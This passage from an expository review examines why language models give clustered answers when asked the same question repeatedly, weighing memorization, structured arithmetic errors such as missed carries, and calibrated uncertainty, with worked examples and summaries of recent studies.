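They also measured how well each model remembered each riddle, by giving it the first 40% of the words and asking it to continue the text exactly. A one-standard-deviation increase in this score raised the odds of a correct answer to the original riddle by 43% and lowered the odds for the altered version by 24%. This links the errors to memory of the particular riddle rather than to a general habit of looking for tricks.

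A model can memorize a riddle and still answer an altered version correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the original riddles almost word for word, but on the altered versions Claude was right 35% of the time and Gemini 86%.

This experiment included repeated responses, but its results combine all the riddles, so the 50.7% average doesn't show whether the responses to any single riddle were split. Other studies can't show this either. Malek and colleagues generated one solution per puzzle. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found many stock solutions among answers to 149 altered versions of 25 puzzles, but they sampled at temperature 0. The evidence that old answers persist is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they divide the responses to a single question.

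### Old answers and old methods

Sometimes the remembered and computed answers both appear in one response. *ReverseMath* (2026) reverses known mathematics problems so that the model has to find a different quantity. In one case, the original answer was 20 and the new answer was −1. The model correctly derived −1, then wrote that a number of feet can't be negative and that 100 − |−1| equals 20. The expression equals 99, so recall of the original answer, not the calculation, explains the 20. Models gave the original answer more often on older benchmarks, which they are more likely to have seen in training.

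Tasks with changed rules are harder to interpret. In *MatheMagic* (2025), models had to infer new arithmetic rules from examples, and they returned the standard answer more often than chance would explain. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes a model that was told to add and subtract before multiplying but kept the usual order. For 2 + 3 × 4, the new rule gives 20 and the usual one gives 14. A model can calculate 14 without having seen that problem before, so it remembers a method. Cases like this fit the strategy view at least as well as the view that a remembered answer competes with a computed one.

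A model may also take an old answer from the prompt rather than from memory. *LastingBench* (2025) changed HotpotQA questions to contradict the originals, and Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, still gave the original answer to 40% of them. But the accompanying passages stayed the same, so the model could have taken the answer from them.

### The shift-cipher study

An earlier experiment separated memory from two other influences by finding a task where each predicts a different pattern. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had models decode shift ciphers step by step. A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of 3, A becomes D. They considered three influences:

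- If every step carries a risk of error, accuracy should fall as the shift grows. A model that can count in either direction should do worst around 13, the middle of the alphabet.
- If the model relies on memory, accuracy should be much higher at 13 than at other shifts, because 13 is by far the most common shift in online text.
- If the model favors probable text, it should decode ordinary messages more accurately than strange ones, even at the same shift.

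All three patterns appeared. Accuracy generally fell with larger shifts, was higher for probable messages, and had a peak at 13. The peak is good evidence of memory, because counting errors would make accuracy low there.

The results also separate memory of a common task from a general tendency to give probable answers, although both come from frequency in the training text. However, Prabhakar and colleagues compared accuracy across messages, so their results don't show how repeated answers to one message are distributed. The peak at 13 could also come from a well-practised way of replacing letters, even if the model had never seen those particular messages.

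### Models that memorize false answers

Results on altered problems suggest that a model either recalls an answer or computes one. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) examined what happens inside a model when it recalls an answer. They trained small models from scratch on two tasks and made 5% of the training answers false.

In the first task, the model learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples. The false totals in the training set differed from the true ones in every digit, so correct addition would not produce any part of them. For example, 3012 + 2473 is 5485, but the training set might give 7143. The second task used two-step questions about invented people. If Adam's mentor is Drew, and Drew has a crush on Helen, then Helen is the answer to "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The false examples gave another name instead of Helen.

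By the end of training, the models almost always gave these false answers, which requires remembering them, and almost always answered new questions correctly, which requires working them out.

The addition model first learned to calculate. After 4,000 steps, it gave the true total for nearly all the training examples that had false answers, although it had never seen those true totals. It started to replace them with the false answers only after about 5,000 steps.

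Du and colleagues then tested whether the trained model skips the calculation when it recognizes a false example, or calculates the true answer and then overrides it. At each layer, or stage of the model's processing, they read off which first digit the layer's result favored. In the second-to-last layer, this was the true digit for about 50% of the false examples and the false digit for about 10%. In the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. So in many cases the model had computed the correct digit and then replaced it.

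The two-step questions gave a similar result. The correct name was detectable inside the model in more than 30% of the false examples, compared with 5% by chance. The researchers also removed the information that identifies the person in the middle, such as Drew. The model needs this information to work out the answer but, in principle, not to recall a memorized false one. Removing it harmed the computed answers more, but it also made the memorized answers considerably less likely, so the model's recall depended partly on its reasoning.

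In the addition model, the memorized answers came from small exceptions to the calculation. One false example gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. One unit in the network normally responded strongly to totals between 7,000 and 9,000. After the model memorized the false total, the unit's response to this sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18, though its overall response pattern stayed largely the same. When the researchers restored the units' earlier responses, the model reproduced the memorized answers much less accurately, but its answers to new sums hardly changed.

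These findings complicate the formula with r, which assumes that the model recalls the answer in some responses and computes it in others. One pass through the model can contain support for both answers, and a random draw at a single token could then select either. In that case, r would describe the balance between the two answers at the output, and it would be wrong to label each response as recalled or computed.

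How far this applies to large language models is uncertain. The models in the study were very small, didn't write out their reasoning, and gave the memorized answer almost every time, so their answers did not split between the memorized and the computed one. Du and colleagues suggest that when a small change to a question disrupts a memory, the model gives the computed answer instead. In the altered puzzles, however, models often still gave the old answer after such a change, which suggests that it came from a broader association, not from the memory of one exact puzzle.

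### Written working can help a model remember

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether a response that shows its working must have computed its answer. They used two sets of 1,000 factual questions that mostly leave nothing to work out, such as the year in which someone joined a hall of fame. They collected up to 100 responses per question from each of three models, with reasoning mode on and with it off.

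On both sets of questions, the models were more likely to give the correct answer at least once with reasoning on. In some cases, the share of questions with at least one correct answer nearly doubled. The models already had the information, and reasoning made it easier to retrieve.

Some of the benefit came from the extra processing alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase once helped less.

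Related facts helped further. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. The researchers extracted facts like these from the reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning off. This improved the results more than meaningless text of similar length did. Listing the kings helps the model retrieve a name it has stored, even though the list looks like working.

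Recall can therefore vary between responses, depending on which facts the model writes first. If different facts lead to different names, recall alone could produce several clusters. False facts also seem to make a correct answer less likely. On one set, 41.4% of responses were correct when every stated fact was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

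Hard questions could explain much of this gap, because they produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared responses to the same question and fitted a line to the two accuracy rates. A slope of 1 would mean no difference, and they found slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. But some rates came from as few as ten responses, and the resulting sampling noise also flattens a fitted line, so the effect within a single question may be smaller than these slopes suggest.

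### When a repeated wrong answer is evidence of memorization

A model can give the same wrong answer many times without having memorized it. It may be using a method with a built-in mistake that leads to the same answer each time, or, on a multiple-choice test, it may prefer one option letter.

Evidence about the training text can help show whether a model remembered an answer, but finding the question online is not enough. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) makes this point about a widely used multiple-choice test. To explain a wrong answer by exact recall, researchers would also need to find that wrong answer alongside the question. The official answer to the AIME problem about binomial coefficients is 39, so memory of the answer key can't explain why 0 and 501 were the most common responses.

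*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates a stricter definition called counterfactual memorization. It compares models trained with an item x and models trained without it:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x with x in training − average accuracy on x without x in training

If 90% of the models trained on an item answer it correctly, and 85% of those not trained on it do, training on the item accounts for only 5 percentage points. Researchers could also compare how often each group gives a particular wrong answer. These comparisons provide direct evidence, but training a large model many times is usually too expensive.

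Internal measurements don't yet offer an easy way to tell whether a model remembered or computed an answer. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) used a single measurement inside a small Qwen3 model to separate mathematics problems from factual questions with 99.75% accuracy. A program that used only the words of the questions reached 96%. Both methods distinguish types of question without showing how the model arrived at a particular answer.

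The remaining option is to change the problem, but a fall in accuracy alone is weak evidence. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined school mathematics problems that other researchers had altered to test for memorization. The altered problems contained larger numbers, which made the arithmetic harder for some models. Changing only the story avoids this difficulty. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports almost perfect results on famous probability problems and much worse results when the story changes. This suggests that the familiar wording helps, but it doesn't show that the wrong answers came from memory.

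Even an answer that fits the old problem and contradicts the new one may not be memorized. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) found such answers to altered puzzles about unfamiliar languages. The models could have memorized the original solutions or fallen back on patterns from widely used languages, and the study does not distinguish between these explanations.

A better test changes the numbers so that recall and a faulty method would give different wrong answers. In the shop example, adding the percentages gives back the starting price of $100. If the price starts at $250 instead, the correct answer is $240 and the same mistake gives $250. A second cluster that moves to $250 suggests the faulty method, while one that stays at $100 suggests a remembered answer.

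## The view that approximate calculation produces the clusters

On this view, the model uses the same method in every response but calculates slightly inaccurately, and its mistakes produce a few particular values. In the mixture formula, the hidden value z is the mistake a response makes, if any. This would explain the clusters without assuming that the model switches strategies or recalls an old answer.

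A number consists of separate digits, so an error in one digit moves the answer by at least that digit's place value. Suppose a model adds 341,725 and 252,344, which total 594,069. If it misses the carry from the hundreds to the thousands, it writes 593,069, which is too low by exactly 1,000. The same slip can't produce 593,500 or any other value in between. An error that produces a particular wrong value is a structured error, unlike measurement errors, which scatter closely around the correct value.

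### Two calculations inside one answer

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One process estimates the total while another, running in parallel, works out the last digit exactly. The estimate is near 92, and the last digit is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

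Suppose the estimate had been 89 instead. The closest number ending in 5 is 85, so the answer would be 10 below the correct total, although the estimate was only 6 below it.

Both processes contribute to each answer, whereas strategies differ from one response to another. So finding several calculations inside a model is not evidence that its responses fall into groups.

When asked how it found the total, Claude instead describes the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. Anthropic says its analysis captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

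Studies of how models represent numbers also support this view. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models place numbers along a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring. Some parts of the representation repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, so 36, 46 and 56 share a position in the cycle of ten. Other parts track the size of the number. If a model got the position in the cycle of ten right but the size wrong, its answer would be off by a multiple of 10.

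### Mistakes in a single digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama 3 8B, now an old model, 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals below 1,000 and measured the size of its mistakes. Most of the wrong totals were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected only one digit, and often not the last one. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, the model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 831 or 834.

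Llama 3 has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so it writes each of these totals in one step. The errors therefore can't come from writing one digit after another. They suggest that the model also represents a number by its digits internally.

To test this, Levy and Geva trained probes, small programs that read information from a model's internal state. Probes trained to read each decimal digit separately recovered the complete number 91% of the time, while probes trained to read the number as a single value did so less than 1% of the time.

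The researchers also changed one digit in the model's internal state by 5, for example to turn 375 into 325, while the model was adding zero to the number. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and a number close to it in about half. The digit representation therefore affects the output, although the model probably uses other information too.

Levy and Geva suggest that storing digits separately protects a model from small inaccuracies. If a model stored 120 as one quantity, a 1% error could turn the number into 121. The same error would be too small to change a separately stored digit. Storing digits separately would therefore make mistakes less frequent but larger.

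### A carry as a noisy threshold

A language model usually writes a total from the left, so it has to anticipate a carry before it has written the digits that produce it. A person adding on paper avoids this problem by starting from the right. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Shape of Addition* that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down.

They call the true value of this quantity the carry potential, Φ. For any column, it is:

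Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum, without carries, of the digits one column to the right, r₂ is the same sum two columns to the right, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. Adding the last two digits of each number as two-digit numbers and dividing by 100 gives the same result, (23 + 92 + 36)/100 = 1.51. The correct carry is the whole-number part, 1, which makes the hundreds digit 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the total 651.

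Wen and colleagues assume that the model's estimate equals Φ plus a normally distributed random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. When Φ is 1.51, an error of 0.1 in either direction still gives a carry of 1. If the third number is 183 instead of 136, Φ is 1.98. The correct carry is still 1, but an error of only +0.02 makes the model carry 2 and write 7 instead of 6 in the hundreds place.

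The chance of a wrong carry is:

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

In this formula, δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The first term covers estimates that fall below the correct whole number, and the second covers estimates that reach the next one. With σ = 0.05, the formula gives:

| Carry potential | Distance to the nearest whole number | Chance of a wrong carry |
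|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.50 | practically 0% |
| 1.90 | 0.10 | 2% |
| 1.95 | 0.05 | 16% |
| 1.98 | 0.02 | 34% |
| 2.02 | 0.02 | 34% |

To test the formula, the researchers had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solve 10,000 problems, each adding three 10-digit numbers. Its error rate rose sharply when the carry potential was near a whole number and was lowest about halfway between whole numbers. The formula fit best with a σ of about 0.05, accounting for 80% of the variation in the error rates. At the digit position they studied most closely, 93% of the wrong digits were off by one.

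The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. It also appeared when Qwen3-4B added more numbers, but σ rose to 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five. At σ = 0.25, the model has about a 5% chance of carrying the wrong digit even when the carry potential is 1.50.

In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues tested whether the carry is the weak point. They used probes to read the column sum and the carry from the model's internal state, then combined the two to reconstruct each digit. This method got 86.7% of the digits right. Substituting the true carry raised the figure to 96.0%, while substituting the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%. The model's information about the carry was thus less reliable than its information about the column sum.

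### What varies between repeated answers

These experiments don't directly explain why one question gets several answers. Wen and colleagues always took the most probable token, so the random error in their formula describes differences between problems. If the model received the same sum again, its internal state before the first digit would be practically the same, and it would choose the same digit.

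The theory applies to repeated answers only if we also assume that the two possible digits have similar probabilities when the carry potential is close to a whole number. Random sampling would then return one digit in some responses and the other in the rest. In the sum with a carry potential of 1.98, the answers might divide between 698 and 798. The answers to the physics question, which split between 9.8 and 8.9, show that a single digit can divide responses, although that case didn't involve a carry.

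Some evidence supports this assumption. The internal states behind off-by-one errors tended to lie between the states typical of the two digits. Wen and colleagues also pushed individual states towards a higher or lower carry. Two wrong digits became correct after pushes of about 0.1 and 0.3 on the researchers' scale, whereas two correct digits changed only after pushes of about 0.5.

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) found similar signs in Gemma 2 2B, an older small model. They collected sums of two three-digit numbers, half of which the model had answered wrongly. Probes could read the first digit of the correct total from the model's internal state with over 90% accuracy, and the digit the model was about to write with similar accuracy.

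A model can therefore contain information about both digits at once, but this doesn't show that both are likely outputs. The correct digit might be readable from the model's internal state even if the model gives the wrong one 99% of the time.

Writing out the working adds another source of variation, because each response then contains different text before the calculation. This text changes the model's internal state and could change the estimated carry, so the error might vary between responses much as the formula describes.

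For a cluster to form, responses with the same slip must also end at the same number. In one example from Wen and colleagues, the correct total was 1,315,288,899,060 and Qwen3-4B gave 1,315,289,000,060. The slip began when the model wrote a 9 instead of an 8, but the next three digits also changed, from 899 to 000, so the answer was too high by 101,000 instead of a round million or thousand. If the later digits differ between responses, one slip could produce many answer classes.

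### Frequent errors in long additions

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested whether large commercial models make mistakes of this kind. They asked each model to add two random numbers of equal length and write only the answer, with 100 problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew longer, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually added the numbers with a short program, and its errors came from not using the program or miscopying the result.

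Two types of mistake accounted for most of the errors:

- In a close-carry error, the model handles a borderline carry wrongly. It carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when the column adds up to 10. The column total includes any carry from the right.
- In a misalignment error, the model shifts one of the numbers before adding. For 555,555 + 123,456, shifting the first number by one place gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011.

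The table shows the share of each model's errors that fit one of these types. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Errors explained |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |

Chance can't explain these figures. About 20% of columns have a close carry, and only one of the nine possible wrong digits next to such a column fits the definition, so a random wrong digit would count as a close-carry error about 2% of the time. An answer counts as misaligned only if its first six digits match a shifted sum, and Bie and colleagues put the chance of an accidental match at about 0.002%.

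Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close-carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 erred mainly by misaligning the numbers.

The size of the shift seems to depend on how a model divides numbers into tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which appear to read digits in groups of three, most often shifted numbers by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to read one digit at a time, usually shifted numbers by one place. GPT-5 also reads groups of three, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end.

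Bie and colleagues measured the edit distance of each wrong answer, which is the number of digit insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct it. For numbers of 40 to 80 digits, the distribution of these distances had two peaks for most models, one at small distances and one at large. Many of the small distances came from close-carry errors, which change few digits, and many of the large ones from misalignment, which can change almost every digit.

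However, this pattern appears across different problems. Each model answered each sum once, so the two peaks are not answer clusters. The same slips may produce clusters when a model answers one sum repeatedly, but this is an inference, and it depends on how often each slip recurs.

If a model misaligns the numbers in the same way each time, it could reach the same wrong total each time. This is less likely in long sums, because models tend to make further mistakes as they continue. Two responses with the same misalignment can therefore start with the same digits but end differently, so Bie and colleagues checked only the first six digits for misalignment.

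### From separate slips to clusters

Bie and colleagues describe close-carry errors with a simple model. At each close carry, the language model makes an error with probability p, independently of the others. With n close carries, the chance of a correct answer is therefore (1 − p)^n.

The sum at the start of this section, 341,725 + 252,344, has three close carries. The ten-thousands digits and the units digits each add up to 9, and the hundreds digits add up to 10. If p is 5%, the answer is correct 0.95³ = 85.7% of the time. The first error falls at the leftmost close carry 5% of the time, at the second 0.95 × 5% = 4.75%, and at the third 0.95² × 5% = 4.5%.

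These errors affect three different digits. Assuming that a slip changes only one digit, the full distribution is:

| Answer | Difference from the correct total | Probability if p = 5% | Probability if p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 594,069 | none | 85.7% | 51.2% |
| 694,069 | +100,000 | 4.5% | 12.8% |
| 593,069 | −1,000 | 4.5% | 12.8% |
| 594,079 | +10 | 4.5% | 12.8% |
| Other totals, with two or three slips | various | 0.7% | 10.4% |

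The three wrong answers are equally probable because each contains exactly one error and two correct carries. With a cluster threshold of 10%, all three form clusters at a 20% error rate, but none do at 5%. A model can therefore produce four clusters with a single method, but only if it makes errors often.

Longer sums produce more errors but make clusters less likely, because the errors, though still structured, are spread over more values. If a sum has n close carries that each go wrong with probability p, the probability of any particular answer with one slip is p(1 − p)^(n − 1). This is highest when p equals 1/n. The maximum is 25% for two close carries, 14.8% for three, 10.5% for four and 8.2% for five. At a threshold of 10%, no wrong answer can form a cluster if a sum has five or more such carries.

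To test this model, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which were typically about 75 digits long. They counted how many carries each language model got right before its first close-carry error. The results often matched the prediction closely, with Gemma 3 27B matching best. Several models made errors at the last close carry less often than predicted.

If the risks are equal, no single-slip answer on such long sums can have a probability above about 2.5%. But the risks may be unequal, because the test averages over many problems and its result would be much the same if some close carries were far riskier than others, as long as the risk didn't depend on their position.

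The carry potential gives a reason to expect such differences. When two numbers are added and a column totals 9, the potential for the next column lies between 0.90 and 1. With σ = 0.05, the risk ranges from 2% to nearly 50%. For the three close carries in the example, the formula gives risks of about 12%, 8% and 2%. If one carry in a sum has a risk near 50% and the others have almost none, the answers will form two clusters of similar size.

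Structured errors are harder to recognize when the addition is only one step in a problem. If an intermediate total is wrong by 10 and the model then multiplies it by 7, the final answer is wrong by 70. In the AIME problem about binomial coefficients, the common wrong answer 501 differs from the correct answer by 462. One missed carry in the last step can't explain that difference, but an earlier error could have contributed.

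### Multiplication follows a different pattern

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested whether the carry formula also explains errors in multiplication. They gave 16,991 problems to five small open models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. The largest problems were three-digit by four-digit multiplications. The models had to answer without written working, and the researchers always took the most probable token.

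The formula did not fit Qwen3.5-2B's errors on products of two two-digit numbers. The errors did not gather near whole-number values of the carry potential. The best fit had an R² of −1.74, so it predicted the error rates less accurately than their average would have.

Bolton and colleagues suggest two reasons. To multiply, the model must calculate several partial products and add them, so errors from different stages mix. Carries also become much larger. When a model adds three numbers, the carry potential stays below 3, but in 99 × 99 it reaches 17.

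Qwen3.5-2B's errors still followed patterns. In the tens column, 92.7% of the 3,542 wrong digits had the same parity as the correct digit (both odd or both even). The rate by chance is 44.4%, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity. In the two highest columns, 64% and 85% of the wrong digits were instead off by one.

The product of 47 and 68 is 3,196. If a model gets only the tens digit wrong and that digit is still odd, the possible answers are 3,116, 3,136, 3,156 and 3,176. Because the errors could be split among four separate values, a cluster would form only if the model gave one of them much more often than the others.

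The other models preserved parity less often or not at all. The rate in the tens column was 69.5% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, 67.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and close to chance for Llama-3.2-3B and the Gemma 4 model. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference between the two Qwen3.5 models, because the smaller one was correct more often (60.8% compared with 56.4%). One small model's typical errors are therefore a poor guide to another's, and larger models may make other kinds of errors.

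Models do make carry errors in multiplication when they write out the steps. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes mistakes that two small models made in their written working when multiplying four-digit numbers. The models sometimes added or missed a carry wrongly where a column totalled 9 or 10, as in the long additions. They also got single digits wrong and wrote totals that were off by a small amount. The last step of long multiplication is an addition, so an error there can again shift the answer by a whole place value.

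### Rounded estimates

Approximate calculation can also produce clusters when a question asks for an estimate, because a model may round its result. Suppose a model's internal estimates of the number of seats in a theatre follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1,200 and a standard deviation of 150. If the model rounds to the nearest 500, about 63% of its answers will be 1,000 and 37% will be 1,500. The internal estimates have a single peak at 1,200, but none of the answers is 1,200. If the model rounds deliberately as part of its method, the strategy view also covers this case.

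Models do favour round numbers in some tasks. *One Size Fits None* (2026) examined investment advice in which models suggested what percentage of a person's money to put into each type of asset. Without web search, 89% to 100% of the percentages were multiples of 5 across models, compared with 20% if all whole numbers were equally likely. When the models had to search the web, the share fell to 63% to 69% for the GPT-5.4 family, but only to 96%, from 100%, for the older GPT-4o.

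The preference is not universal. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examined which numbers models choose when they can pick any number in a range. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, chose multiples of 5 that are not multiples of 10 somewhat more often than chance. The ratio to chance was 1.41 for numbers up to 10 and 1.10 for numbers up to 100. Models trained further to follow instructions avoided round numbers.

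Choosing a number freely and recommending an investment percentage are both different from estimating a quantity. These results make it plausible that answers to a question like the one about theatre seats will gather at round values, but they don't test this. They also show that the effect depends on the task, so a researcher can't assume that every peak at a round number comes from rounding.

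## The view that clusters express the model's uncertainty

On this view, the clusters are competing answers that the question and the training text leave open, and each cluster's share of the responses is the model's probability that its answer is right. If a model gives a singer's year of birth as 1948 in 70% of its responses and as 1950 in the other 30%, then on this view the model's probability that 1948 is right is 70%.

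The three views discussed so far explain where the different answers come from. The uncertainty view also claims that a cluster's share of the responses matches the chance that its answer is right, which researchers can test by comparing the shares with how often the answers are right. This can be true alongside another explanation. For example, some responses might recall 1948 and others might derive 1950 from the singer's age, and each year's share could still match its chance of being right.

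### Three sources of uncertainty

*COMET* (Chun, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, gives "What color is the mouse?" as an example of an ambiguous question, since "mouse" can mean an animal or a computer device. If a picture shows a brown animal beside a black device, the answers may split between brown and black. The hidden value in the mixture formula is then the interpretation of the question.

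The number of answers a question allows doesn't determine how many clusters form. Chun and colleagues distinguish that number from how many answers remain plausible once the model has the image. "Is that a calico cat?" allows two answers, but a clear photo of a tabby leaves only "no". "What letter of the alphabet is on the bottle?" allows 26, and a small, dark photo may leave many of them plausible.

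Training texts can also disagree. During training, the model's loss on a piece of text is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that text. Suppose 60% of the texts about the singer give 1948 and 40% give 1950. If the model gives 1948 a probability of p, its average loss on the year is:

−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 0.6, where it is 0.67, and rises to 0.98 at p = 0.9. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the texts. The correct year doesn't appear in the formula, so if many websites have copied a wrong date, the larger cluster will be the wrong one.

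Clusters can also form because facts change. Texts written before September 2022 name Queen Elizabeth as the British head of state, and later ones name King Charles. If the question gives no year, the sizes of the two clusters may depend on how much of the training text comes from each period. An outdated answer could then form the larger cluster for years after the change.

If missing information causes a split, supplying it should merge the clusters. Asking about the computer mouse should eliminate answers that give the animal's color, and asking for the head of state in 2024 should eliminate answers that name Queen Elizabeth. The token replacements in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* come close to this test, because the name depended on the year the response had already stated. Clarification should help much less when texts disagree about the singer's birth or when a model misses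 a carry, because those questions are already clear. A researcher would need a control, such as an added sentence with no useful information, because any change to a prompt can shift the answers.

### How training on prediction can produce calibration

A cluster's share of the answers will match its chance of being right only if training causes the match. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why training on prediction should do this in base models.

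They study confidence calibration, which means that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. A model's confidence here is the probability of its leading answer class, and its accuracy is how often that class is correct. The argument starts with a model that is badly calibrated:

1. On some group of questions, the leading answer has a probability of 70% but is correct only 60% of the time.
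2. The model could reduce the probability of every wording of its leading answer by the same factor and raise everything else to compensate, so that the leading answer has 60%.
3. The change would lower the average loss. The part that depends on the answer class would fall from 0.696 to 0.673, and the part that depends on the wording would stay the same.
4. Training that minimizes the loss should therefore already have made this change, provided the model could learn it.

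The same reasoning works for any level of confidence. Let c be the probability of the leading answer and a the share of questions on which it is correct. If the model multiplies the probability of the leading answer by e^τ and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1, its average loss changes by:

ln(1 − c + c × e^τ) − a × τ

At τ = 0 the change in loss is zero, and its slope is c − a. A slightly negative τ therefore lowers the loss if the model is overconfident (c > a), and a slightly positive τ lowers it if the model is underconfident (c < a). When c equals a, the slope is zero, and no value of τ lowers the loss because the curve bends upward everywhere.

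Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's leading answers are perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no adjustment of this kind, based only on the model's confidence, can lower its loss on those questions. The theorem holds for any model and any way of sorting responses into classes. A more general version covers approximately calibrated models, where the possible reduction in loss is small but not zero.

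The theorem doesn't show that real models reach this state, so the researchers assume that a base model has already learned every improvement that is easy for it to learn. Earlier theoretical work supports a weaker form of this assumption. The researchers also assume that this holds for each test set separately, although the model trained on a much broader mix of text.

### Why the model has to foresee its answers

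The adjustment applies to whole answers, but a model sets probabilities one token at a time. To make an answer less likely, the model has to start adjusting probabilities at the first token, before it has generated the answer.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the leading answer, Canberra, has a probability of 70%. To reduce this to 60%, the model has to change the probability of each possible first word according to where that word leads. It multiplies each probability by 1 + g × (e^τ − 1) and rescales the results, where g is the chance that a response starting with that word will end with Canberra. With invented starting values, the probabilities change as follows:

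| First word | Chance of ending with Canberra | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 100% | 40% | 34% |
| The | 75% | 40% | 39% |
| Sydney | 0% | 20% | 27% |

After "The", the model adjusts further, which lowers the chance of ending with Canberra from 75% to 66%. The total is then 0.34 + 0.39 × 0.66, or 60%.

To make these changes, the model needs an estimate of g at every step, including the start. This requires estimating only how likely the model is to give each answer, not which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with these estimates needs only a small extra computation to make the changes.

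The estimate should be easy for a simple factual question, but on a hard mathematics problem the model may be unable to predict its final answer until it has written most of the working. The theory therefore predicts good calibration when a base model answers directly, but not necessarily when it writes a chain of thought. It also does not guarantee good calibration for models later trained for a goal other than predicting text.

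### Tests on four sets of questions

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

Each prompt included five worked examples in one of three styles, which led the model to answer briefly, in a full sentence or with a chain of thought. The researchers generated 50 responses per question at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They compared confidence with accuracy across up to 10,000 questions from each question set. In total, they ran more than 650 evaluations across different combinations of model, style and question set.

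Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether briefly or in a full sentence, meaning that their confidence closely matched their accuracy. Larger models gave more correct answers, but models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones.

Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident, and a comparison of three related versions of Mistral-7B suggests why. The base model and a version trained on example responses were better calibrated than a version that also underwent direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the preferred response in each pair. Training on example responses still uses the prediction loss, so the theory applies, but DPO uses a different loss.

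Rewarding a model for correct answers favors always giving the answer most likely to be right. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance, a model that gives the first with probability p and the second otherwise gets an average reward of 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. The prediction loss instead favors a 60/40 split. A model trained with this reward may therefore produce a single cluster even when it is quite uncertain.

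These results depend on the choice of questions. Nakkiran and colleagues expect worse calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common human misconceptions, because its correct answers differ from what people often write. The same problem arises with the singer's birthday when most websites give the wrong year. The model may accurately reproduce the disagreement in the texts and still be overconfident about the truth.

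### Why chains of thought made base models underconfident

On both sets of mathematics problems, base models were well calibrated when they answered directly but underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning.

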